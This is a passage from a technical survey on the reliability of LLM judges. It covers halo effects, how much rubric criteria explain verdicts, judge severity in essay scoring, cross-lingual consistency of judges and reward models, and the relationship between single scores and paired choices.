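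### Halo and true correlation

A high correlation between two sets of scores does not prove halo, because good qualities often do go together. Write q for the quality that the rubric names, g for the general impression and h for the weight that the judge gives to this impression:

$$x_j = (1-h)\,q_j + h\,g + e_j$$

Suppose the true accuracy and clarity of a set of answers have equal variance and correlate at 0.5, and g is the average of the two. With h = 0.5 and no noise, the judge's accuracy and clarity scores correlate at 0.85. A judge with no halo would produce the same correlation on answers whose true accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.85. To tell the two judges apart, a researcher needs to know the true values or change one quality while holding the other fixed.

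In the multitrait-multimethod matrix, an effect specific to one framing lowers the agreement between framings, but halo raises it if the judge's general impression is the same under all of them.

### What a judge of general goodness would look like

The *general-impression hypothesis* is the extreme case, h = 1. The judge reads how good a response is overall, whatever the rubric asks for. Its results would differ from those of a judge that follows the rubric in only some tests:

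| Change | Judge that follows the rubric | Judge of general goodness |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | same scores | same scores |
| Instruction reworded or translated | same scores | same scores |
| "Accuracy" replaced by "friendliness" | new scores | same scores |
| Tone improved, accuracy scored | same score | higher score |

A study that only reworded or translated the instruction would therefore find a judge that scores only general goodness extremely stable. In the matrix, every correlation would equal the reliability, say 0.90. The additive model would estimate a framing share of zero and a correlation of 1 between the qualities. A small framing share is reassuring only if the judge's scores also distinguish the qualities.

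Early evidence for the hypothesis that the judge scores one general impression came from Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*. GPT-3.5 scored the news summaries in SummEval for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most of the correlations between these scores were clearly higher than those between the matching human ratings, and scores for one quality sometimes agreed better with human ratings of another quality than with ratings of the same one. The model's written assessments of one quality also contained remarks about others. Noise in the human ratings may account for part of the gap in correlations, because noise lowers correlations and the researchers reduced it in the model's scores by sampling them repeatedly.

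Hu and colleagues then designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage a single quality. For example, they put verbs in the wrong form to damage grammar, or reversed a fact to create a contradiction. They concluded that even GPT-4 confused the qualities with one another. Both models are now old, but edits of this kind are still one of the few ways to distinguish a halo effect from a true correlation between qualities.

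### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own verdicts on the rubric's criteria. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Four judges compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, choosing one of five verdicts for each criterion, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". In the same reply, the judge then gave an overall verdict on the same scale.

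Let f be the score on each criterion and o the overall score for comparison i. The researchers fitted

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

and calculated R², the share of the variance in o that the equation reproduces. The rest is unexplained. They also tried an equation with squares and products of the criterion scores, which never raised R² by more than 0.04. The table gives the unexplained share under the better equation, along with the share of criterion verdicts that the program could not extract from the reply.

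| Judge | Unexplained variance | Failed extractions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% | 0.6–2.7% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% | 7.9–40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–21.3% |

On average, about 55% of the variance was unexplained. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not apply the rubric they receive. A judge might, for instance, base its overall verdict on length, which would be a different construct. But the unexplained variance could also have other causes.

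The equation may have the wrong form. The judge was told to consider how much each criterion should count for the task at hand, but the equation uses the same weights for every task. Suppose accuracy and style are unrelated, and a judge decides half of its tasks on accuracy alone and the other half on style alone. Each verdict then follows one criterion exactly, but the best single equation gives each criterion a weight of 0.5 and explains only half the variance. Adding squares and products of the criterion scores would not explain any more of it.

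Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that a rubric that lists criteria without ranking them does not determine a winner when the criteria conflict. They told judges which response won on each of five criteria and instructed them to name no winner if the criteria conflicted. Six open-weight models without reasoning handled every clear case correctly, but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same response after the two swapped places, that response had won on more of the criteria. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments.

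These judges filled the gap with their own rule, which was to count criteria. A count is close to a weighted sum, so the equation would account for most of it. Only weights that vary between tasks could leave half the variance unexplained.

Noise is another possible cause. The program recorded a failed extraction as "no preference". If the overall verdict in the same reply was readable, this artificial tie would weaken the link between the verdict and the criteria. That may matter for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but GPT-4o-mini had almost no failures and its unexplained share was still 26%. Rerunning the comparisons would show how much of the unexplained share is noise.

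Whatever its cause, the unexplained variance is evidence against a pure general impression. If all six verdicts in a reply reflected one impression, the five criteria would predict the overall verdict very well. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most criteria and interpret them as a collapse into a single dimension. If the overall verdict also correlated with each criterion at 0.93, the criteria would explain 92% of its variance, but they explain 45%. The high correlations are therefore probably between the compared models' rankings on each criterion, where noise in single verdicts averages out.

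At that level, a true correlation is likely, because the first set of models ranges from OPT-125M, a very small 2022 model, to GPT-4. The judge's rubric also states that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which adds to the overlap.

### How Elo ratings hide the problem

Arena-Hard-Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to give each language model one rating, similar to a chess player's Elo rating. When Feuer and colleagues predicted the overall ratings from the ratings on each criterion, R² rose to 0.998. Readers could not tell from the final leaderboard that the criteria had explained less than half the variance in the underlying verdicts.

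Much of this improvement comes from averaging. Each rating summarises hundreds of comparisons, so noise and task-to-task changes in the weights largely cancel out. Another part arises because the equation with squares and products has 21 coefficients and each set contains only 10 to 12 models, so the equation can fit the ratings of any one set perfectly.

The ratings are also not evidence that the judge can separate the criteria, because a judge that scored only general goodness would produce the same near-perfect R².

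### Twelve judges, 2,377 essays

Essay marking allows a closer look at halo because each essay receives several separate scores. In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges from four providers marked 2,377 essays. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and the judges scored each one from 0 to 200 on five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked every essay. Each judge marked each essay three times, but Claude Sonnet 4 has no English results because its provider withdrew access partway through the study.

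The judges differed most in severity. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in level does not affect a correlation. On the English essays, the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the essay set, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%.

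Some judges gave higher scores than others on average, and this accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Portuguese scores. Disagreements between judges about particular essays accounted for another 14.3%, and changes in a judge's scores between reruns for 7.8%. Averaging reruns therefore made a judge's scores more stable without making them accurate. Subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points, so most of the error did not come from differences in overall strictness.

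Sunkavalli also tested two changes of framing. In the first, 11 judges marked some of the essays with a paraphrased rubric, and their order of severity was compared with their order under the original. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English. If no judges tied, about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped places in Portuguese and 12 in English. A team that picks a lenient judge under one English wording may find it relatively strict under another.

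The other change replaced the five-competency analytic rubric with a holistic one that asked for a single score from 0 to 1,000. This moved severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge, or roughly 140 points in one direction and 75 in the other. The holistic rubric also leaves the weighting of the competencies to the judge, so these shifts may combine a change in strictness with a change in what the score measures.

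The scores also showed signs of a change of scale. In two of the four English essay sets, all 11 judges scored more severely as essay quality rose. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth. A single correction per judge would therefore leave some essays with scores that are too high and others with scores that are too low.

### A halo comparison that reversed

To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model like Sachdeva and Boudol's, with one overall level for each essay. The *residuals* are the differences between the actual scores and those the model predicts. If a judge's general impression of an essay is more favorable than the other raters', the judge's residuals for that essay tend to be positive on all five competencies. Halo is the average correlation between the residuals for different competencies.

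The planned comparison used judges' scores for the Portuguese essays and human scores for two sets of English essays. The judges averaged 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49, against 0.15 for the people. This was just enough to meet the preregistered criterion for greater halo in judges. But the essays, languages and scoring categories all differed. When the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the people, the result reversed:

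| Essay set | Judges, median (range) | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not preregistered. Another reason for caution is that the people's halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model contained only people, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also contained the judges. With 11 judges and two people, an essay's overall level mostly reflects the judges' scores. If both people score an essay high and the judges score it low, the model can count the people's shared opinion as halo in the people.

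The same feature limits how well the measure can test the general-impression hypothesis. If all the judges shared one impression of an essay, the model would count that impression as the essay's overall level and remove it before calculating the residuals. The statistic therefore detects only impressions that set a judge apart from the others.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

In the original audit, a judge wrote all five Portuguese scores in one reply, so one score could influence the next. Sunkavalli therefore had six inexpensive judges rescore 125 essays with a separate call for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a drop. The essays were the same, so a true correlation between the competencies can't explain the difference. Some of the drop may come from noise, though, because chance variation within one reply can move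 all five scores together, while separate calls vary independently.

Reducing halo should make the scores more accurate, but the evidence that separate calls help is mixed. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites earlier work in which separate calls tended to improve agreement with people. A larger and more recent comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), found no general gain. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each judged 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels, once with a separate call per criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call.

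| Judge | Verdicts that differ between the two methods | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Extra disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 points |

The rerun covered about a tenth of the responses, and the last column compares the methods on those responses only. All three values are clearly above zero, although the two methods were run eight days apart and an unannounced model update could have contributed. The method therefore changes verdicts, but it did not consistently change their accuracy. There were 27 comparisons, one for each judge and set of responses. The methods were within 5 points of each other in 16 of them, and 7 were inconclusive. The other four showed clear differences, two in favour of each method.

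The two gains for the whole rubric, about 6 points each, were on essays by learners of English. For Luna, accuracy on syntax rose from 13.2% to 30.6%, while accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%. Luna's scores also moved from 1.28 to 1.05 levels below the human labels, so much of its gain may come from scoring less strictly.

These accuracies are an imperfect test of halo because human labels can contain halo too. In HelpSteer2, one of the seven benchmarks, the human labels for correctness correlate at 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness. A judge that ignored correctness and scored helpfulness instead would still match the correctness labels well, and removing its halo might lower its measured accuracy.

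Feuer and colleagues also scored criteria separately. The absolute scores changed greatly, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. This is weak evidence against a halo effect, since models that differ widely in overall quality would keep their order with or without one.

### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that a rubric's text reveals much about a judge's verdicts. The researchers trained a small text classifier on about 43,000 rubric items from HealthBench and the verdicts that a 7-billion-parameter judge had reached with them. Without seeing the conversation or the response, the classifier predicted the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88% (guessing would give 50%), depending on which model had written the responses. If the judge scored only general goodness, it would ignore the rubric, and the rubric's text should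 reveal little about its verdicts.

The researchers suspect that a rubric's wording partly determines the verdict. Items with words such as "not" and "fails" were more often judged "violated". But some requirements are harder to meet than others. Few answers name the exact starting dose of a drug, while many advise seeing a doctor, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) supports this more benign explanation. Its experiments varied the rubric while holding the responses and judges fixed, and the rubric's content affected strictness more than the choice of judge did.

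The reversed rubrics from the same HealthBench study separate these explanations better, because a reversed criterion should produce the opposite verdict however hard the original was. Many verdicts did not change, and nearly all of those were "violated". For responses by Gemma, 82.4% of pairs stayed at "violated" and 0.8% at "satisfied". The judge could have given the responses a low rating overall, or it could have tended to answer "violated" whatever the input.

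In the companion experiment, which reversed the responses instead of the rubrics, the unchanged verdicts split almost evenly, with 21.7% of pairs staying at "satisfied" and 22.7% at "violated". A general impression could explain that split if both responses in a pair were similarly good overall, but a habit of answering "violated" can't. Another 17.8% of verdicts changed in the wrong direction, which suggests that this small judge often misread the responses or the rubric.

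### How much of the hypothesis survives

The judges that researchers have tested most thoroughly do not score responses on a general impression alone. The judges that Weng and colleagues tested changed many verdicts when a lenient safety policy replaced a strict one. A judge that scored only a general impression would have changed no more verdicts than it would on a rerun. Asking for each score separately would also make no difference to such a judge, apart from noise.

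A partial version fits the evidence better. The judges in Sunkavalli's audit showed some halo, but the amount varied widely. Chen and colleagues found judges that were steady under harmless edits but missed two in three real changes to a claim, as judges with a large h would. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of responses with graded criteria. A shared general impression could produce this, but so could shared strictness or noise in the labels.

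A team can estimate h for its own judge by editing responses and measuring how the scores change. Suppose an edit raises an answer's true clarity by 4 points without changing its accuracy, and the general impression is again the average of the two. A judge without halo raises the clarity score by 4 points and leaves the accuracy score unchanged. With h = 0.5, the clarity score rises by 3 points and the accuracy score by 1. A judge that scores only the general impression raises both by 2.

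## The same judgment in different languages

A shop that starts selling headphones in Finland may want its judge to work in Finnish. That can involve several changes at once:

| What changes | Example | Should the accuracy score change? |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the instruction | "Rate accuracy 1 to 10" becomes Finnish, but the answer stays in English | no |
| Language of the response | the answer becomes Finnish | no, if the translation is faithful |
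| Quality of the response | the translation turns "30 days" into "30 working days" | yes |

Translating the instruction changes only the framing, because the response stays the same. Translating the response is an edit that should preserve the construct, but a bad translation lowers the response's true quality, and a good judge should then give it a lower score. Many studies make two or three of these changes together.

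### Keeping quality the same

Researchers can attribute a score difference to the judge only if the responses in each language are of equal quality. Ordinary texts rarely meet this condition. For example, the Portuguese and English essays Sunkavalli used came from different exams.

The most common solution is translation followed by human checks. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English set of better and worse responses, into 23 languages. People then checked the translations and removed prompts with several errors or concepts specific to English. When speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish chose the better response in a sample of pairs, their choices matched the English labels in 80% to 87% of cases before this clean-up and 94% to 98% afterwards. Reward models were 1 to 3 points more accurate with Google's translations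 than with those of a weaker system, so translation quality affected the results.

Even a correct translation can read differently from text originally written in that language. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o favours machine-translated text, most strongly in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

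Back-translation turns every response into English so that the judge reads only English. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared the scores of the translated and original responses. The score distributions were close for most languages but less so for Zulu, where translation probably lost information. Individual scores may have changed even where the distributions were similar, and back-translation can also remove features such as a formal "you".

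In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) avoided translating responses by having six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same templates. The judge, GPT-5-mini, gave all six models lower grammar scores in Estonian than in the other two languages. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.61 in Estonian, 2.22 in Finnish and 2.23 in Hungarian. The judge may be stricter in Estonian, or the models may write worse Estonian. Estonian readers did find the dialogues unnatural, but Chung and Freienthal did not ask Finnish or Hungarian readers.

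### Accurate rankings with unequal scores

On M-RewardBench, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better response 83.5% of the time on average, with little variation between languages (81.9% to 85.2%). Prompted judges scored about 3 points lower on average in other languages than in English, and classifier reward models more than 8 points lower. Scores have since risen. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports 88.2% for a classifier reward model whose preference training was only in English, and 90.8% for a prompted judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

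A judge can be similarly accurate in two languages and still reach different verdicts. If it were 85% accurate in both English and Finnish, it could disagree with itself on up to 30% of pairs. Gureja and colleagues found that no model agreed perfectly with its own English verdicts, and that Llama 3 70B was more consistent than Gemma 2 9B but less accurate.

Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure whether a judge is stricter in some languages than in others, since both responses in a pair are in the same language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, therefore compared the scores that four prompted judges and four classifier reward models gave the same content in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the prompted judges' averages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored high, while Italian, French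 and Spanish scored low.

Such shifts matter when a team uses one cut-off for all languages. On safety items, one classifier correctly ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. With a shared cut-off, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

The prompted judges received their instructions in the language of the response, so their results can't separate the effect of translating the instructions from the effect of translating the question and response. The classifiers received no instructions, yet they favoured low-resource languages even more consistently. The rank correlation between a language's average score from the classifiers and its share of web pages was −0.81. Translating the question and response is therefore enough to produce the effect, at least in classifiers.

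Most of the gap in acceptance rates between languages looks like a change in strictness, since correcting each language by a constant removed 60.9% of it on average. The spread of scores also differed between languages, which suggests a change of scale. Particular items scoring unusually high or low in particular languages accounted for 18.8% of the variance in the centred scores. That could reflect a change of construct, but translation errors would produce the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as professionally human-translated, whereas Gureja and colleagues describe machine translation with human checks, so errors are a more serious possibility than Zhou and colleagues' description implies. The classifiers also gave the lowest scores to English, the only untranslated language, which is consistent with a bias towards translated text.

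Zhou and colleagues suspect that models give higher scores when they are uncertain. Scores were indeed higher in languages whose text was less predictable to a model (a rank correlation of 0.81). But within a single language, the less predictable chat responses usually scored lower, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

Language-specific cut-offs have a weakness too, because the system must first identify the language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Under the English cut-off, acceptance rose from 50% to 75%.

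### What low agreement means

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked five judges to assess the same answers in different languages. The instructions stayed in English and named the language of the answer. Across five tasks and 25 languages, the average Fleiss' κ was about 0.3. This statistic corrects the observed agreement P for the agreement P_e that chance would produce:

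$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

A κ of 0.3 sounds alarming, but its meaning depends on how often the judge gives each verdict. Every answer in the study was a reference answer, so a perfect judge would call all of them correct. If a judge says "correct" with probability c, then P_e = c² + (1 − c)², and we can recover P from the published figures:

| Judge and task | Called correct | κ | Agreement between two languages |
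|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama have almost the same κ, but GPT-3.5 rarely changed its verdict, while Llama changed its verdict on about two in five answers. GPT-4o has by far the highest κ of the three but changed its verdict more often than GPT-3.5. The average κ of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence about how often language changes a verdict. It also counts any variation between reruns as a difference between languages.

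Using only reference answers has another drawback, because a judge that approved everything would look excellent. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports accuracy alongside κ for a similar reason. Its basic judge was more accurate on a story-completion test than on a causal reasoning test (74% against 59%) but less consistent across languages (κ of 0.24 against 0.40).

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) has the same statistical problem. Six judges answered yes-or-no questions about responses to 356 queries, in English and in Google translations into five other languages. When the queries concerned violence and other obvious harms, the judges recognised refusals consistently, with Krippendorff's α between 0.86 and 0.99. For advice in areas such as finance, α for refusal fell to 0 for two judges even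 though more than 99% of their verdicts matched. Almost none of these responses were refusals, so a single stray "yes" could sharply lower α.

Judgments of cultural sensitivity were less consistent. For the queries about obvious harms, α ranged from 0.02 to 0.80 depending on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an α of 0.17 and its verdicts matched only 58% of the time, so rare verdicts can't explain its low α.

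### Translating only the instruction

Chung and Freienthal also tested the effect of the instruction's language on its own. A native speaker translated the instruction into Estonian, and GPT-5-mini rescored the same Estonian dialogues with it. The scores changed by less than 0.05, so translating the instruction made almost no difference for this judge and language.

Other judges' scores change more. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compares nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges in 27 languages. Most of the texts they scored were human-written references. Translating the instruction, rubric and score definitions raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The largest drop for a single language was 2.16 points, for Yoruba.

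Gemma's increase probably overstates the effect of language. The baseline was a plain prompt with an English instruction, under which Gemma gave unusually low scores. Its scores also rose under other kinds of prompt. A fairer comparison would pair the translated prompt with an otherwise identical English version. Aya's drop is harder to dismiss, so the Estonian result is not a general rule.

Overall, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy explained 1.2%. The interaction between them explained another 5.6%, so a strategy that makes one judge more generous may make another stricter.

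Mehrabi and colleagues' translation data also show that differences in translation quality can easily be mistaken for an effect of language. Language appeared to explain 32.5% of the variance in translation scores, but this fell to 3.0% when the researchers removed the one dataset with machine outputs of varying quality.

In their Finno-Ugric study, Chung and Freienthal report that the six models' grammar ranking was stable across languages but their coherence ranking was not. Kendall's τ for coherence was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. These values are hard to reconcile with the average coherence scores they publish, which put the models in nearly the same order in all three languages and give a τ of about 0.8. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 take the top two places in each language with scores close to the maximum of 3, so a tiny difference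 decides which is first.

The judge's accuracy in recovering each dialogue's original settings, such as the type of problem, varied more clearly between languages. For GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy was the highest of the six models in Estonian (0.62) but only 0.34 in Finnish, while for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.36 in Estonian to 0.62 in Finnish. As Chung and Freienthal acknowledge, even this variation may reflect real differences between the dialogues.

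### When the answer and the question use different languages

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, left the user's question in its original language and translated only the response. They took 100 questions about cultural knowledge in each of ten languages and scored ten language versions of every response. If Δ is the difference between a translated response's score and the original's, their consistency measure is

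$$e^{-k|\Delta|}$$

where k sets how quickly the measure falls. It equals 1 when the scores are identical. Consistency varied widely between classifier reward models, and the better ones were usually more consistent. Two of the models favoured English.

But identical scores may not be the right target here. Someone who asks in Chinese and gets an answer in Arabic may not be able to read it. The answer can be just as accurate as one in Chinese but much less helpful, and a classifier reward model has no instruction specifying which quality to score.

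A related experiment compared the effects of changing the language and changing the cultural content of questions in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. The strongest models were more sensitive to a change in the central cultural fact than to a change of language, while the weaker ones were more sensitive to language. For generative models, however, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each response, which may differ from the score it would write when prompted.

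Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, showed four judges 419 pairs of responses in English, Chinese, and a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of preferences differed from the English ones. Since *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that 14% of pairwise verdicts flip on a rerun, noise could account for many of these differences. Yin also had judges compare two versions of the same answer in different languages. Most verdicts were ties, and the rest more often favoured Chinese, so the judges showed no general preference for English.

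### The same judgment with a different "yes"

Yes-saying can also differ between languages. Huang and colleagues collected 1.1 million replies about moral stories from eight models in six languages. They asked each question in two opposite wordings, such as "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?". As with negated questions, combining the two wordings separates the judgment from the yes-saying bias. Here the judgment is the share of replies that call the act wrong, averaged over the two wordings, and the bias is half the difference between the two shares.

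Suppose a model calls an act wrong in 60% of its German replies to "Was it wrong?" and in 80% of its German replies to "Was it right?". In Japanese, the shares are 50% and 90%. The average across the two questions is 70% in both languages, but the bias towards "no" is 10 points in German and 20 in Japanese. A researcher who counted only "yes" replies to "Was it wrong?" would report that the model is more tolerant in Japanese.

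All 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no" on plain questions, by 11 points on average. More than half of the variance in this lean was specific to particular combinations of model and language, so a single correction per language would not remove it. The judgments were steadier. When models chose between full statements such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", a model's score for the same story differed by 0.10 on average between languages, compared with 0.15 between two models in the same language.

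Negative questions cause a more serious problem. After a question like "Wasn't it wrong?", a "yes" meant "it was wrong" in 97% of English replies and 91% of French ones, but only 21% of Chinese ones. The researchers had a model read the full sentence of each reply. A fixed rule for interpreting only the first word disagreed with this reading on 3.3% of plain questions and 31.3% of negative ones. When read in full, replies to negative questions gave almost the same judgments as replies to plain questions.

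If a team scores a judge by the first word of its output, the judge's verdict could appear to reverse in Chinese even though its assessment of the response is the same. The models in this study gave moral verdicts, but a team can easily apply the lesson by having its judge choose between "The answer is accurate" and "The answer is inaccurate" in each language.

### Finding the items that change

An average difference between languages can come from all items shifting a little or from a few shifting a lot. In educational testing, an item shows *differential item functioning* when people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group, such as the language they take the test in.

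Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such items in two translated benchmarks. They fitted a Rasch model in each language to estimate every item's difficulty in log-odds. Difficulties from two languages are not directly comparable, because a whole benchmark may be harder in Swahili than in English. They therefore aligned the scales using *anchor items*, the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. If the anchors are 0.5 harder in Swahili and another item is 1.6 harder, that item has an extra shift of 1.1, which alone would reduce a 50% chance of success to 25%.

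On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages, an average of 48.3% of the tested items had a significant shift relative to English. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in seven languages, the average was 31.8%. Swahili had the highest share of shifted items on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%.

These results come from test questions that language models answer, so they don't directly cover judges that score responses. The method could work for judges if a team treated responses as items and had bilingual readers confirm that the anchor responses are equally good in both languages. Statistical stability alone would not be enough, because if a judge added half a point to every Hindi response, the anchors would shift with the rest and the analysis would not flag any single item.

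### When equal scores would be the mistake

A faithful translation should keep its accuracy score, as assumed so far, because the return period is 30 days in any language, but it may not deserve the same politeness score. "Thirty days." might be an acceptable reply from a shop in one language, while its literal translation leaves out a form of address that customers elsewhere expect. The translation then states the same fact less politely, so a judge that gives both replies the same politeness score is wrong about at least one of them.

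This is consistent with measurement invariance, which requires equal scores only for responses of equal quality. Literal translations are therefore unsuitable for testing politeness. A better test would use replies that differ in wording but that readers of each language consider equally polite.

Matching such replies is difficult because human raters also differ in strictness. Zhou and colleagues mention that a restaurant with 3.5 stars on the Japanese site Tabelog may be excellent, while one with 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary. Similarly, a Finnish reply and a Japanese reply may not be equally polite even if readers of each language rate them 4 out of 5. Bilingual readers who rate both versions would help, though they may not share the expectations of people who speak only one of the languages.

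Translated benchmarks can hide this problem. Gureja and colleagues found cases where people preferred one response in English and a different one in another language. In their check with native speakers, most disagreements came from safety items where the annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful response to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as annotation errors and updated the labels after talking to the annotators. That makes sense if the benchmark is meant to test one safety standard everywhere, but if the construct were appropriateness, the same procedure would erase a real cultural difference.

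Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead built their benchmark from separate material for ten cultures, including idioms, customs and survey questions about values. Reward models that scored well on it also tended to produce better results on cultural tasks, whereas scores on M-RewardBench predicted those results only weakly. But the questions are no longer parallel across languages. The top model chose the best response 83.4% of the time in German and 69.9% in Arabic, perhaps only because the Arabic questions are harder.

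The inconsistent verdicts on cultural sensitivity are ambiguous for the same reason. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked whether a response took account of the cultural cues in the query. Under a narrow reading of this criterion, the verdict should be the same in Hindi as in English, because translation keeps the names and places. But the verdict could reasonably change if the criterion is whether the advice suits a Hindi speaker. No one can tell which verdict is wrong unless the instruction specifies whose expectations count.

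## Single scores, paired comparisons and changes of input format

Translating an instruction does not change the kind of verdict requested. "Rate accuracy 1 to 10" produces a number in both English and Finnish, while "Which of these two answers is more accurate?" produces a choice. The material the judge reads can also change form while the instruction stays the same, for example through typos, extra quotation marks or a new layout for the final answer.

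### What scores and choices imply about the scale

A pointwise score rates a response on a fixed scale, so it depends on how strict the judge is, and two responses can tie by receiving the same score. A pairwise choice shows only which of two responses the judge prefers. It is unaffected by strictness or by anything else that raises both responses equally, such as an easy question. It also does not show whether either response is good.

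If one scale lies behind both formats, the scores should predict the choices. Let s_A and s_B be the average scores of two answers to the same question over many runs, and let p be the probability that the judge chooses A when it reads A first. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Here k converts points into log-odds and c is the effect of appearing first. With k = 1.5 and no position effect, an answer that leads by one point has an 82% chance of winning, and one that leads by 0.2 points has a 57% chance. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes c, just as averaging over a question and its negation removes a bias toward answering yes.

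Adding the term d(z_A − z_B) tests whether politeness z affects the choice beyond its effect on the scores. If one scale explains both formats, d is zero. Suppose the curt, correct headphones answer averages 7 and the friendly "60 days" answer averages 5. With k = 1.5, the judge should choose the correct answer 95% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, and the friendly answer is four steps more polite, each step lowers the log-odds of choosing the correct answer by about 0.65. The judge is then giving politeness more weight in the comparison than in the single scores.

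If a judge's preferences reflect a single scale, this also implies that their log-odds add up. A judge that prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time should prefer A to C 84% of the time. One cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is weak evidence against a single scale. If its errors are independent, this judge would produce a cycle in about 15% of such triples. The rate would be 25% if the three answers were equally good.

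### Conflicts that come from rounding

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, counted conflicts between judges' scores and choices on 10,800 pairs of responses. A conflict occurred when a judge chose the lower-scoring response, declared a tie despite unequal scores, or picked a winner despite equal scores. With scores from 1 to 5, conflicts occurred on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o.

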